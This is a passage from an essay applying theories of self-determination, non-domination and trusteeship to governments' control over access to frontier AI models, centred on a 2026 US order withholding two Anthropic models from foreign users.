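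### The argument from experiment

Nobody yet knows which rules for frontier models work best, and countries want different things from the technology. If each country makes its own rules, governments can copy what succeeds elsewhere and avoid what fails, while a mistake in a single global rule would affect everyone. Defenders of this view conclude that separate national decisions will produce better rules over time, and that those rules will suit the people who live under them.

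Oxford political theorist David Miller supports the point about fit in *Justice for Earthlings* (2013), where he argues that principles of justice always grow out of particular social contexts. As a practical example, Froman reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the Indian hosts of the same AI summit in New Delhi concentrated on equal access, climate and growth instead of the catastrophic risks that occupy many Western specialists. A country that fears being left out may reasonably accept more risk than one that already has the best models.

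Separate national rules are expensive. Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that companies facing a hundred regulatory systems would need separate compliance teams and products for different countries. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from a security research centre in Beijing, warns of conflicting standards and duplicated work. Those who think each state should decide for itself can accept these points, since states are free to harmonise their rules whenever the savings are worth it.

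A more serious difficulty is that a national experiment is fair to people in other countries only if any harm from its failure stays within the country running it. A country that lets doctors use AI for diagnosis is mostly experimenting on its own patients, and it can stop. But if it permits the release of a dangerous open-weight model, people everywhere are exposed to the risk, and nobody can recall the copies. So the argument works well for rules about how people use AI inside a country, but badly for decisions about what leaves it.

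### The value of governing together

The arguments so far defend national decision-making as a means to something else, such as good security policy. Other philosophers think a people's self-government matters in itself. Gadomski, in *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, observes that self-determination usually means freedom from interference in law and diplomacy, but that this meaning is unpopular among philosophers, who want to know what the freedom is for.

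Miller answers, as Gadomski quotes him, that a group can "shape its surroundings" in light of its common aims and values. Christopher Heath Wellman argues from freedom of association that a political community, like a person, may choose whom to join with. Stilz compares citizens with a few people who run a coffee shop together, to show how members of a group can act on a shared will. If these accounts are right, a people that has decided for itself how much risk to take with frontier models loses something when outsiders overrule it, even if the outsiders judge the risk better.

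These philosophers developed their accounts largely in debates about immigration, and the accounts don't automatically apply to AI. Wellman's argument can even support the opposite conclusion. The June order overrode the wishes of two American companies, Anthropic and Legion, to work with foreigners, so anyone using his argument to defend the order has to explain why the nation's freedom of association should outweigh that of its members.

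People who value self-government disagree about what it implies for outsiders. Gadomski lists Stilz among the philosophers who deny that it gives states a right to exclude migrants. He adds that any definition of "the people" will leave out some who are deeply affected, so someone must explain why the group's claim overrides theirs.

A people is also distinct from its government. Gadomski cites Chandran Kukathas, who argues that a state has interests of its own and is not simply the agent of its society. The June order, which Lutnick imposed by private letter, is a poor example of a people acting together. Legislation that Congress had debated openly would have a better claim to be the Americans' own decision.

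### Withholding a model abroad and refusing one at home

The principle of non-interference protects states that receive models as well as states that supply them. If the United States may decline to supply a model, then Brazil or France may ban the same model, require tests before anyone sells it, or keep it out of schools. A dependent state that rejected the principle because of the June order would also lose its best argument against a producer state that pressed it to accept an unwanted product. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* makes a related argument against Young, that weaker democratic nations need a right to non-interference and that the federal world order she favours cannot come about without one.

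American officials sometimes object when other countries use this freedom. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, went to Brussels and criticised the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. He called it "the biggest point of friction" between the US and the EU, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026). The EU remained free to ignore his criticism, which did not amount to interference.

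All states have the same formal right to decide for themselves, but they are not equally powerful. Froman puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 per cent and China's at about 15, though he thinks the Chinese figure is probably too low. A small country that refuses a frontier model deprives the developer of one market, whereas a producer state that refuses to supply one may leave other countries without an equal substitute.

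### Sovereignty in American, Chinese and European statements

Kratsios gave the plainest official statement of the view in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, and he warned that some international efforts would sacrifice "national self-determination". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that the United States did endorse the summit's non-binding declaration. That is consistent with the view, because a state that signs a voluntary text can still decide for itself.

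But Kratsios also used the word sovereignty to sell American technology. He told other countries they could have AI infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control", and said of what American companies would build, "it's yours." Helberg took a different line in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* on 23 June, while Anthropic's two models were still unavailable. He argued that countries which try to own every layer of AI will end up with inferior copies of last year's technology. He urged them to specialise within coalitions of trusted partners, such as the State Department's Pax Silica initiative on AI and chip supply chains.

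Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* compares these two positions with the June order and points out that neither man said what assurance a partner has that Washington will not withdraw the technology. This is a fair criticism of the sales pitch, but a weaker one of the principle, which concerns legal authority rather than supply.

Chinese statements combine a claim to independence with demands on other states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and names the United Nations as the main channel for cooperation. In *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the ministry took the ordinary non-interference position that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and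 that no country should impose rules on others unilaterally.

The ministry went further, complaining that somebody was deliberately cutting supply chains and calling on countries to keep them open. In Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping similarly opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, interpreted this as a rebuke to the United States for restricting technology sharing.

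A state's right to choose its own AI products does not oblige anyone to supply them. If China wants open supply chains to be an obligation, it needs a further principle, which would also limit its own freedom to withhold Chinese models. Xi's call for a "consensus-based" global framework fits better with the view that each state decides for itself, because under a strict rule of consensus no state has to accept a rule it opposes.

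European governments have mostly asked for the ability to act independently. Austria initiated the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which according to the Council of the EU (2025) aimed to let Europeans make their own decisions about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors". In it, EU member states define digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions, which includes setting and enforcing their own laws. They deny that it means isolation or protectionism. The declaration is a political commitment. Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticises it for saying too little about fundamental rights.

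All three governments claim authority over AI at home, and none admits in these statements that a foreign government is entitled to share in its decisions. This is some evidence of what governments will accept, but not evidence that they are right, since each also says things about sovereignty that suit its commercial position.

### When one people's choice settles another's options

If every people has a right to decide for itself, no people has a right to decide for another. But when a producer state withdraws a model, it changes what a dependent state can do and sometimes leaves it with few options. Applied consistently, the right may seem to forbid the decisions its defenders want to protect.

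Defenders answer that losing a benefit is not interference. A farmer who stops selling milk to the next village is not governing it. After 12 June the British parliament could still pay for a British model, buy a French one or regulate whatever was on sale. International law generally leaves a state free to stop trading with another unless it has agreed otherwise. And if every refusal to supply were interference, no people could decide anything about its exports, so a right meant to protect each people's decisions would prevent some of them.

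This reply is sound when a country has never had the model, or has lost it but can find a tolerable replacement, which covers most of what happened in June. It does not cover a government's decision to permit a dangerous model that criminals then use against a hospital abroad, because that is a harm and not a lost benefit. A government that knew of the danger and allowed the release anyway has done more than leave other countries alone, although a defender can say that the criminals interfered and the government did not. Even Nagel's short list includes protection from violence.

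Ownership also matters. Suppose an American company sells a foreign government a complete system, installed in that government's own data centre, and the US government later orders the company to disable it. Kratsios had told such buyers that what American companies built would belong to them. Disabling the system would therefore be closer to taking a buyer's property in another country than to withdrawing a service.

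The reply also fails when a state uses withdrawal as a threat. If Washington told the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act or lose access to frontier models, it would be trying to make a decision that belongs to the EU, which the non-interference model is meant to rule out. Lutnick made no such demand in June, but he kept the power to reimpose the controls. An ally that wants to keep its access may therefore avoid annoying Washington even if no official has threatened it, and under the non-interference model that ally has no grounds for complaint.

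## The view that self-determination is a relation between peoples

Under the non-interference model, an ally that drops a policy because it fears losing American AI models is as free as before, because nobody has interfered with it. Young thought such results showed a fault in the model. She argued instead that a people fully governs itself only if it also has a share in regulating its dealings with the peoples around it. If she is right, the US government may owe its allies a say in the terms on which it can withdraw a frontier model.

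### Peoples that cannot keep apart

Young begins by observing that peoples cannot always choose how much they deal with one another, because many live close together or intermingled, and one people's decisions about water, trade or jobs change what its neighbours can do.

Young suggests starting with indigenous peoples, whom most writers on the subject treat as an exception. They usually live in small groups scattered among other people. Almost none of these peoples believes it has achieved full self-determination or wants to secede and found a state. They must therefore want a kind of self-determination other than sole authority over a large territory, and Young thinks this kind would suit other peoples better too.

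Young then argues that a stronger people can leave a weaker one's institutions alone and still "determine conditions under which the weaker party is forced to act". Her example is the United States and Mexico. The American government seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs, but Young says that it arguably dominates Mexico. The two economies depend on each other and the United States is much more powerful, so American officials and companies can limit the options of the Mexican government and of many of the people it governs. Young doesn't name a particular decision, but a new American tariff on car parts would be an example. It would change no Mexican law, but a Mexican government that had counted on taxes from car-parts factories would have to rewrite its budget.

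Young keeps a presumption that outsiders should not interfere in a people's affairs. But outsiders who believe a people's actions harm them can claim a right to negotiate about those actions. Young proposes a common body for such disputes, which would give its members equal status and could override the presumption to stop one member from dominating another.

Young calls this arrangement federalism, although it can be much looser than the American or German kind. Two members can deal with each other without going through a centre, and members can have different powers. She suggests the centre may need to handle little more than disputes about the constitution, a common currency, trade between members and the shared environment. Britain and the United States could therefore apply her idea to AI through a joint committee, without waiting for a world authority.

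Young also wants stronger members to support weak ones until they can run their own affairs and negotiate competently. Some people find it contradictory that indigenous peoples ask for both self-government and public money to pay for it. She answers that without the money many of them could not govern themselves at all. A poor country that asks for both independence and help with computing power could make the same argument.

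Young says her account of self-determination applies in principle to the whole world, but her argument is most convincing for close neighbours. Israelis and Palestinians, her main case, draw on the same scarce water and cannot move away from each other, whereas a British hospital can cancel its subscription to a frontier model. How well her argument applies to frontier models therefore depends on how hard it would be for a country to stop using them.

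### Why a kind master still dominates

Young took the idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who had applied it only to individuals. Pettit belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which goes back to ancient Rome. In the interview *What Is Republicanism* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), he explains the Roman view that a slave is unfree simply because he has a master, even if the master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

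Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) later extended the theory to states. One party dominates another in a choice if it can intentionally interfere in that choice without the other's permission or control. Interference might involve removing an option, attaching a penalty to one, or deceiving the other party about the options. Domination comes in degrees, and it is greatest when a party could interfere without losing anything or meeting opposition.

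Pettit imagines a colonial government that protects its subjects well from one another. They are still not free, because the government treats them well out of good will and nothing would stop it from treating them badly. Similarly, an American administration might keep every model available to Britain out of friendship. British hospitals would then have excellent service, but keeping it would depend on the next administration being friendly too.

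A limit that a state accepts by treaty is different because the state has endorsed it. Pettit therefore objects to power that the weaker party does not control, not to constraint as such.

He suggests judging whether one state dominates another by asking whether their representatives can talk straight to each other. Neither side should have to use "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", or be entitled to speak as a master. France did fairly well by this test in June 2026, because Macron openly criticised the American reaction. Britain asked for an exemption, which looks more like supplication. But governments often ask one another for favours, so a single request is weak evidence of domination.

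A state has no feelings, and Pettit thinks dominating one is bad only because of what happens to its citizens. If Britain weakened an online safety law for fear of losing access to American AI models, British voters would no longer fully control that law.

This reasoning gives less protection to countries whose citizens never controlled the government. *The Domination of States* (2016) attributes to Pettit the view that only representative states have a valid claim not to be dominated, and rejects it. It argues that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, by limiting their basic power to decide how they are organized politically. The objection is a good one, because citizens of an autocracy who hope to replace their government have an interest in what foreign powers leave for them to govern.

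Republicans also have an answer to Nagel, who confined justice to people living under a common authority. Ronzoni (2024) holds in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders* that everyone has a claim against everyone else not to be dominated. Nagel was arguing about shares of wealth, which plausibly depend on belonging to the same society. It is much less plausible that other people's power over a person needs justification only if they share a government with him.

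### Whether withdrawing a model is interference

The reply from the previous section, that refusing to supply something is not interference, is still an objection to this view. If the reply is correct, the power to refuse is not a power to interfere, so a producer state that can switch off a model does not dominate anyone under Pettit's definition.

Pettit's examples suggest how to answer this. He describes a multinational company that tells a government it will move abroad unless the government cuts corporation tax. The company doesn't owe the country a factory, and is normally free to close one. But by tying the closure to the tax, it changes the government's options, because the government can no longer keep the tax as it is without losing the jobs.

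Access to a model can be used in the same way. An ally may have no right to use an American model, because that takes an American company's cooperation, but it does have a right to decide whether, for example, to fine an American social network. If Washington can withdraw the model at any time and for any reason, it can make losing the model a consequence of the fine, so it has power over a decision that belongs to the ally.

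Pettit calls the decisions that each people should be able to make without domination its "sovereign liberties". All peoples must be able to exercise these liberties at once, so they exclude harming others. The harms he mentions include one-sided contributions to global problems such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model resembles these cases, since one country makes the choice and the risk spreads everywhere. A producer state therefore could not defend such a release as purely its own affair, even if it did not intend the harm and so did not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense.

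This answer also limits the complaint about withdrawal. Washington gains power over an ally's other decisions only if it can withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose Washington had bound itself to withdraw only dangerous models, and an ally could have an independent panel check its compliance. The ally could still lose a dangerous model, but it could fine the social network without worrying that Washington would withdraw a model in response.

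Young would probably want a broader definition of domination than Pettit's. On her account, a stronger people can dominate a weaker one by setting the conditions in which it acts, even without making a threat. This describes real dependence better, but its limits are unclear. Almost every large American economic decision sets conditions for Mexico, and they cannot all be wrongs. Pettit's narrower definition is easier to apply to a particular decision about AI.

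### Testing access to a model

How much a producer state dominates another country through a model depends on whether the state can withdraw the model at will, how much the country would lose without it, and which published rules limit withdrawal.

The US government came close to acting at will in June 2026. Lutnick did not need any other department's formal agreement, and the opposition he met came only from Americans, including Anthropic, members of Congress and Legion. The order also put American companies at risk of losing sales and trust, which made it less attractive to repeat. That risk protects an ally only as long as the US government cares about it.

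The published rules did little to help. Lutnick gave no criteria for restoring the models and kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, which could mean almost anything.

Most users probably lost little by doing without the two models, since they could turn to older or rival ones. In June, therefore, the American government had a large and poorly controlled power over something few people yet needed. A similar letter about every American model would have been much more serious.

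An ally's hospitals might use an American hosted model but keep an open-weight model as a backup on computers in their own country and practise switching to it. If the American government withdrew the hosted model, the hospitals would lose a day or two and get somewhat worse results afterwards. The American government could still act at will and may have published no rules, but it would have little power over the ally, whose ministers could fine American companies or criticise American policy without endangering patients.

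Woodward and Rogoyski recommend much the same to dependent states. For security-critical work, they want these states to regularly test switching from hosted frontier models to open-weight models run domestically. They point out that a US directive of June 2026, NSPM-11, similarly instructs American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

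A second supplier helps an ally only if the first supplier's government cannot stop it too. Two American companies therefore count as one supplier, because the US government can instruct both. A Chinese hosted model would be a real alternative, but it would expose the ally to a second government, and the ally would be safe only while the two governments did not both want to pressure it. Model weights that the ally has already downloaded are safer.

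An ally can also be dependent for some uses of AI and nearly independent for others. An open-weight model that is a few months behind may be good enough to summarise patients' records, but a few months can matter a great deal to people defending a hospital's network from attackers with newer tools.

Suppose an ally has no second supplier. Its hospitals, tax office and power companies have built their systems around one American model, and moving to another would take a year. American officials are friendly and have never mentioned withdrawing access. The ally's finance minister still drops a plan to tax American platforms, because the cabinet doesn't want to risk losing that access. Ronzoni describes this pattern between governments and multinational companies, where the weaker party can adjust in advance merely because the stronger one might act.

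This second ally is dominated even if the United States treats it kindly. Published American criteria would help a little, but Washington could repeal them the next day. An agreement would help more if it listed the permitted grounds for withdrawal, required notice except in emergencies, and let the ally challenge a decision before people whom Washington did not appoint. If the notice period were as long as the ally needed to switch suppliers, the ally would be almost as well protected as the country with a second supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise advise dependent states to negotiate continuity of access between governments, since the exemptions of June 2026 showed that the terms of access are set through diplomacy.

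Companies have their own power over both allies. A developer can raise its prices or leave a market without an order from its government, and *Digital Domination* (2025) warns that technology multinationals are hard to hold accountable through nation states. An agreement that bound only the American government would not limit this power.

### Dependence that a country chose

One objection is that nobody forced the second ally to build its hospitals around an American model. Its officials knew the supplier was foreign and could have paid for a backup model. A customer who risks relying on one supplier to save money has a business problem, and it seems odd to call that domination.

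Republicans can reply that agreeing to a relationship does not remove one party's power over the other. A woman in England in 1800 might choose her husband freely, but once they married, he legally controlled most of her property. Her consent gave him that control without making him accountable for it.

Countries also rarely choose to depend on one foreign supplier. One hospital buys a subscription, then a bank does, and each choice is sensible by itself. By the time the government notices that the whole country relies on that supplier, changing may be expensive.

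Still, consent matters. If a parliament debated a contract that allowed immediate withdrawal and chose it over a decent but more expensive alternative, it has little to complain about when the supplier withdraws. A rich country that could have afforded a standby system but didn't set one up is in a similar position. The objection from consent is much weaker against a country that could not have afforded one.

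No country can avoid dependence altogether, and many would be worse off if they tried. *Sovereign AI* (2025) models a planner who accepts some dependencies, tries to control others, and decides how much weight to give to sovereignty. Openness in the model runs from 0 for a country that cuts itself off to 1 for a highly networked one. The model is useful for thinking about trade-offs, but it leaves out what matters most to republicans, which is whether a country has enforceable rights against its suppliers or relies on their good will. Two countries could differ in this respect and still have the same openness score.

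### How much joint rule follows

Some philosophers accept that self-determination is a relation between peoples but do not conclude that peoples must govern their relations together.

Ariel Zylberman, in "Human Rights and the Rights of States" (2016), describes his account as relational. He grounds human rights in a norm of reciprocal independence between persons, and these rights limit what any public authority may do. But he also defends a version of statism, in which the state has fundamental moral importance and keeps a limited sovereignty. A government could accept this account and still decide by itself when to withdraw a model, as long as it respected the human rights of the people affected. It would owe them restraint but not a say in the decision.

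Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni come closer to Young but also give states the central role. In *What is a Free State*, they argue that globalisation creates unchecked powers that can dominate states, and that people in a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. Their remedy is to make states freer. *Free states for free citizens* summarises their view that international institutions are necessary but must remain under the control of states, and notes that other republicans would go as far as a world federation. Ronzoni borrows a description of the European Union as a union of peoples "who govern together, but not as one". The common institutions should be strong enough to protect each people's freedom without taking over the powers of its state.

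Joint institutions also need citizens who will support them, which is a further reason for caution. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that republicans have to build on the dominant form of solidarity of their time, which is now allegiance to states. He thinks republicans cannot coherently support much stronger global integration until people's identification with humanity begins to outweigh that allegiance. Ronzoni is more hopeful, arguing that peoples facing the same threat can act together out of enlightened self-interest, as workers do in a strike. For example, several dependent states could bargain jointly over access to models without feeling like one people.

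Another objection to Young's proposal, which Levy (2008) makes in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*, is that non-domination concerns the merits of decisions, whereas Young needed a theory of who has the right to make them. Even if everyone agrees that nobody should withdraw a model arbitrarily, that does not settle whether Washington, the G7 or a panel of engineers should decide if a particular jailbreak is dangerous enough to justify withdrawal. Young can answer that whether a power is arbitrary depends partly on who controls it, so the affected people must have some part in the procedure. This seems right, but that part might be a hearing or an appeal, so the answer does not show that they need an equal vote.

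Giving countries an equal vote could also create a new body that dominates them. Pettit includes the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization among the bodies that can dominate a people, and a council on frontier models might do the same. If the G7 ran it, seven rich countries could decide which others counted as trustworthy. If every country had one vote, a majority could keep a model on sale even if it mainly endangered Americans.

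Defenders of joint rule can reduce this danger by keeping the body's powers narrow. It could hear complaints, check a producer state's reasons against agreed criteria and order notice or compensation, but have no power to keep a dangerous model running. Pettit adds that weaker states can combine to resist stronger ones and need not rely on global bodies that powerful states may come to influence. But if every member of the joint body has a veto, the producer state can block any finding against itself, and if no member has one, some will be subject to decisions they opposed. No design removes both problems, so the case for a joint body is strongest where one state's unchecked power is plainly worse than either of them, as it is for the ally with no second supplier.

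Of the four duties, this view most strongly supports notifying and consulting. Taking outsiders' interests into account is not enough by itself, since a kind master does that. Consultation is also not enough if the producer state can ignore what it hears, so the second ally needs at least a right to be given reasons and a right to some review that Washington does not control. The duty to prevent serious harm follows from Pettit's limits on sovereign liberties and applies mainly to releases. Young would add a general duty to accept joint rules, but the arguments here support such a duty only where a country depends heavily on a model and cannot replace it at a bearable cost.

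## The view that governments answer to outsiders they affect

A country that could switch to another frontier model within a week has little claim under the argument about domination, because no foreign government has much power over it. Its hospitals may still lose something when the American government withdraws a model. Benvenisti thinks this effect gives them a modest claim on that government, even without a treaty. Officials must consider the hospitals' interests, hear them and explain the decision, but may then do as they think best.

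### Three reasons to hear foreigners

In the 2013 version of his article on trusteeship, Benvenisti compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He says a state today is more like the owner of a small flat in a tower with two hundred families, where nobody can move out. He would let states keep their powers but attach duties to those powers, because states still make most of the important decisions. He summarised his three arguments for this in a symposium on the legal blog Opinio Juris.

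One argument for this view starts from self-determination. A people governs itself so that its members can control their own lives, but foreign governments now make many of the decisions that shape those lives. If every people considers only its own members, they all lose some of the control that self-determination was supposed to give them. Young argues similarly but reaches a more demanding conclusion.

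Another argument starts from the equal moral worth of individuals. A government may put its own citizens first, but because a British patient matters as much as an American one, it must be able to explain why it treats them differently. American taxes might be a good reason to give American hospitals a subsidised service, but they are a poor reason to cut off a British hospital that pays the full price.

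The remaining argument is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps some territory for its own people owes the rest of the world an explanation. This works better for rivers and oil than for frontier models, which companies build at great expense. Developers do train these models on writing from all over the world, but that seems a better reason to pay the writers than to consult outsiders such as foreign hospitals.

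Benvenisti derives from these arguments the minimum that he thinks any state owes foreigners. Its officials must take foreigners' interests into account when they make and carry out policy, and must give affected foreigners a voice. They must also accommodate foreign interests when the state loses nothing by doing so, and sometimes even when it does lose something, if the alternative is a catastrophe. Ministers, legislatures and courts all have these duties. They have them even if other states do not reciprocate, though officials may weigh a lack of reciprocity when they decide. The United States could not refuse to consider Chinese users' interests merely because China ignores those of American users, but it could count China's conduct as a reason against sharing a model.

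Most of what Benvenisti proposes is procedural and comes from administrative law. For example, a council that plans a road has to publish the plan and listen to objectors, but they can't veto it. He expects hearings to make decisions better informed as well as fairer. That might have been true in June 2026, because Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing the two Anthropic models and may have known something useful about their safeguards.

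A dispute about whaling shows how much discretion the state would keep. The whaling treaty lets a member government permit the killing of whales for research as it "thinks fit". Japan argued that it only had to act in good faith. Australia answered that Japan did not own the whales and had to demonstrate the scientific value of killing them. Benvenisti, in his reply to critics on Opinio Juris, says that if Australia was right, Japan would have to supply more data and seriously consider other views, but would still make the final decision. He calls this an "imperfect" obligation, meaning that no court can enforce it, and relies on public shaming to give it some force. The International Court of Justice went further in 2014 and ordered Japan to revoke the permits, but it was applying a treaty that Japan had joined.

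### What the critics said

Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer at Queen's University Belfast, tested the theory in Opinio Juris on British politicians' debate about whether to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments with much worse records could use the debate as cover for their own defiance. McCrudden would like to say that Britain had to take this into account, but he doubts that Benvenisti has shown why. Benvenisti asserts that people have equal moral worth without explaining what gives them that worth, and the explanation would affect which duties follow. A duty not to violate foreigners' human rights would be a more usual conclusion than a duty to consider foreigners in every policy. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever authorised states to hold territory on its behalf.

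Benvenisti replied that his argument needs no foundation beyond everyone's inherent dignity, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already recognises. He uses "humanity" in his title as shorthand for individual people, and does not claim that they ever met to set up states. His reply answers the objection about history but doesn't settle how far a government's obligations to foreigners extend. An official who accepts that foreigners have equal dignity knows not to torture them, but still doesn't know how much weight to give to a foreign hospital's software subscription.

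McCrudden objected that duties covering every decision that may harm anyone abroad were far from minimal. Benvenisti largely conceded this, and answered that the duties go further still, to a state's failure to improve foreigners' welfare. He cited a judgment in which India's Supreme Court, refusing the drug company Novartis stronger patent protection, endorsed the Indian parliament's wish to keep medicines available to poor people outside India. For frontier models, a government might have to explain why it had never allowed a country access to a model, as well as why it had withdrawn access. Governments make too many decisions to explain all of them to the whole world, so the duty is workable only if it is limited to serious and foreseeable effects. Benvenisti's general statement of the duty does not include that limit.

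McCrudden also worries about weak states, because Haiti would have the same obligations to Americans as the United States has to Haitians. Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz, of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, raised a related objection in Opinio Juris to comparing states to owners in a shared tower. They wrote that some owners have extra votes in the owners' association, and a mansion out of town for when the neighbours become tiresome. In practice the burden would probably vary with how many outsiders a state's rules affect. Haiti's rules on AI affect few Americans, so Haitian officials would have few Americans to hear and far less work than the American government.

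European powers used the language of trusteeship to justify taking colonies, supposedly for the good of the people who lived there. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) acknowledges this history but keeps the word "trustee" as a warning. He writes that "we should not trust our trustees": people have to rely on a trustee whose motives they cannot check, so the trustee must account to them and carry the burden of proof. This is a better answer to the colonial history than it may first appear, because it gives foreigners a right to question a powerful state without giving that state any right to run their affairs.

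McCrudden would prefer to base duties to outsiders on enlightened self-interest, past promises or membership of a common community. Benvenisti replies that none of these would persuade a state that expects nothing in return. For example, at the G7 summit in June 2026, Macron could warn the United States that it would lose French customers. A small, poor country could not make that threat, and an argument from self-interest would do very little for its hospitals.

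Legal support for trusteeship is thin. In the passage of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion quoted in International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026), the trustees are "present generations", not states. According to a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, the court used the idea of fairness between generations to interpret existing rules and did not create a separate duty. Another contributor to the blog, however, reads the whole opinion as a vision of sovereignty as trusteeship of the climate, because the court also limited states through duties to prevent harm and cooperate.

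In his 2026 essay, Benvenisti argues that the court supported his theory when it rejected a purely domestic idea of a state's responsibilities and required states to consider others in how they act. He grants that it also developed the idea in ways he had not foreseen. Jan Klabbers, a professor of international law at Helsinki, had already cautioned in Opinio Juris that the case law is mixed. His example was the court's 2010 judgment about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, which can be read as evidence against a duty to consult.

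Klabbers raised two further questions that Benvenisti had left open. The first is what to do about a state that consistently ignores outsiders, to which Benvenisti's only answer is shaming. The second, which democratic theorists have argued about for decades, is which outsiders a state must consider.

### Everyone affected, or everyone under the rule

The all-affected principle gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) argues that the usual version is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who has a vote. If American officials consider withdrawing a model but leave it on sale, nothing changes for British hospitals that use it. Withdrawal would have affected the hospitals and given them a claim to take part, but nobody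 can know the outcome before the vote. Goodin therefore gives a say to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for a decision about a frontier model could be nearly everyone alive.

Stilz thinks that the principle, understood as a right to a vote or some other direct influence, sacrifices far too much self-determination. A person dining with a large group of friends has more control over her life if she orders her own meal than if the whole table votes on it. Voting alongside seven billion others gives her hardly any control over anything, and the majority may still impose its views on her. Groups also need freedom to make their own decisions. If the Navajo Nation considers teaching its schoolchildren in Navajo, the choice affects textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere, but Stilz believes the Navajo alone should make it.

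Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes and the Americans won. Everyone affected would have had a vote, but the Germans would still have lost their country. Stilz concludes that voting matters less for self-determination than whether citizens share a commitment to a common political enterprise and its way of making decisions. She gives the example of her own academic department, whose members accept appointments they opposed because they value deciding together, and would object if the dean overruled them.

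A worldwide vote on AI would produce similar results. Foreign users of the leading American platforms outnumber American users and could outvote them to keep a model running, even if it mainly endangered American power stations. The principle would also apply to decisions that look domestic. If Brazil considered banning chatbots from its schools, the developers' employees and shareholders in California would have a stake in the decision and could ask for a vote.

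Stilz makes a very strong case against giving a vote to everyone affected. Her case is much weaker against Benvenisti's position, since he never calls for such a vote. She also leaves open whether treating people as equals might require some kind of global democracy for reasons other than self-determination.

Other theorists narrow the group entitled to vote instead. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) examines the other classic principle, the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote on laws to everyone subject to them. This principle explains why a resident, who has to obey the laws, has a better claim to a vote than a disappointed suitor or a textbook salesman.

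The all-subjected principle leaves a large gap for frontier models. A government that permits an open-weight release gives no orders to anyone abroad, so the principle gives no say to people there whom criminals later attack with the model, even though they may suffer far more than someone who loses a subscription. The principle may be a good test of who should vote, but it cannot be a complete account of whom a government should consider.

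### Coercing foreigners or only preventing them

Even for orders that restrict access, people disagree about what it takes to be subject to another state's rule. The fullest argument on this point concerns immigration. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, avoids the all-affected principle and reasons from coercion:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the process that produces the rules.
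2. Its border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
3. So foreigners have a claim to take part in deciding how it controls its border.

Abizadeh objects to one side controlling a border alone. He does not conclude that borders should disappear or that everyone may cross them. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have an open border and set its policy jointly through Canada's federal institutions. He argues that coercion needs special justification because it puts one person under another's will, even if the coerced person still has plenty of good options.

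In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), David Miller answers that border controls prevent people from doing something, which is different from coercing them. *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) explains that, on Miller's view, a state that keeps people out stops them from doing one specific thing and leaves their other options open. Miller's example is Jane, who tells Peter she will go with him to any restaurant except a certain Thai one. She has ruled out an option, but nobody would say she has coerced him.

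Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to the Thai restaurant. He argues that she coerces Peter even if the town has many other restaurants. For Abizadeh, a threat invades a person's autonomy if it involves physical force or leaves the person with too few worthwhile options. He also points out that the law against murder only prevents people from doing something. If preventive laws needed no democratic justification, neither would most of the criminal law.

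Abizadeh makes the stronger case in this exchange about what coercion is. The claim that everyone a state coerces should help make its rules is less obvious. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits that claim to people who are coerced involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who spends two weeks in Canada has to obey Canadian law but gets no vote, which seems fair.

The June order resembles a third version of the restaurant example, in which someone else threatens Jane to stop her from going out with Peter. The threat coerces Jane but not Peter, who loses her company. A British hospital was in Peter's position, because Lutnick threatened only Anthropic. The hospital also kept a reasonable range of options, because older and rival models still worked. The hospital's case therefore fails both of Abizadeh's tests for a coercive threat.

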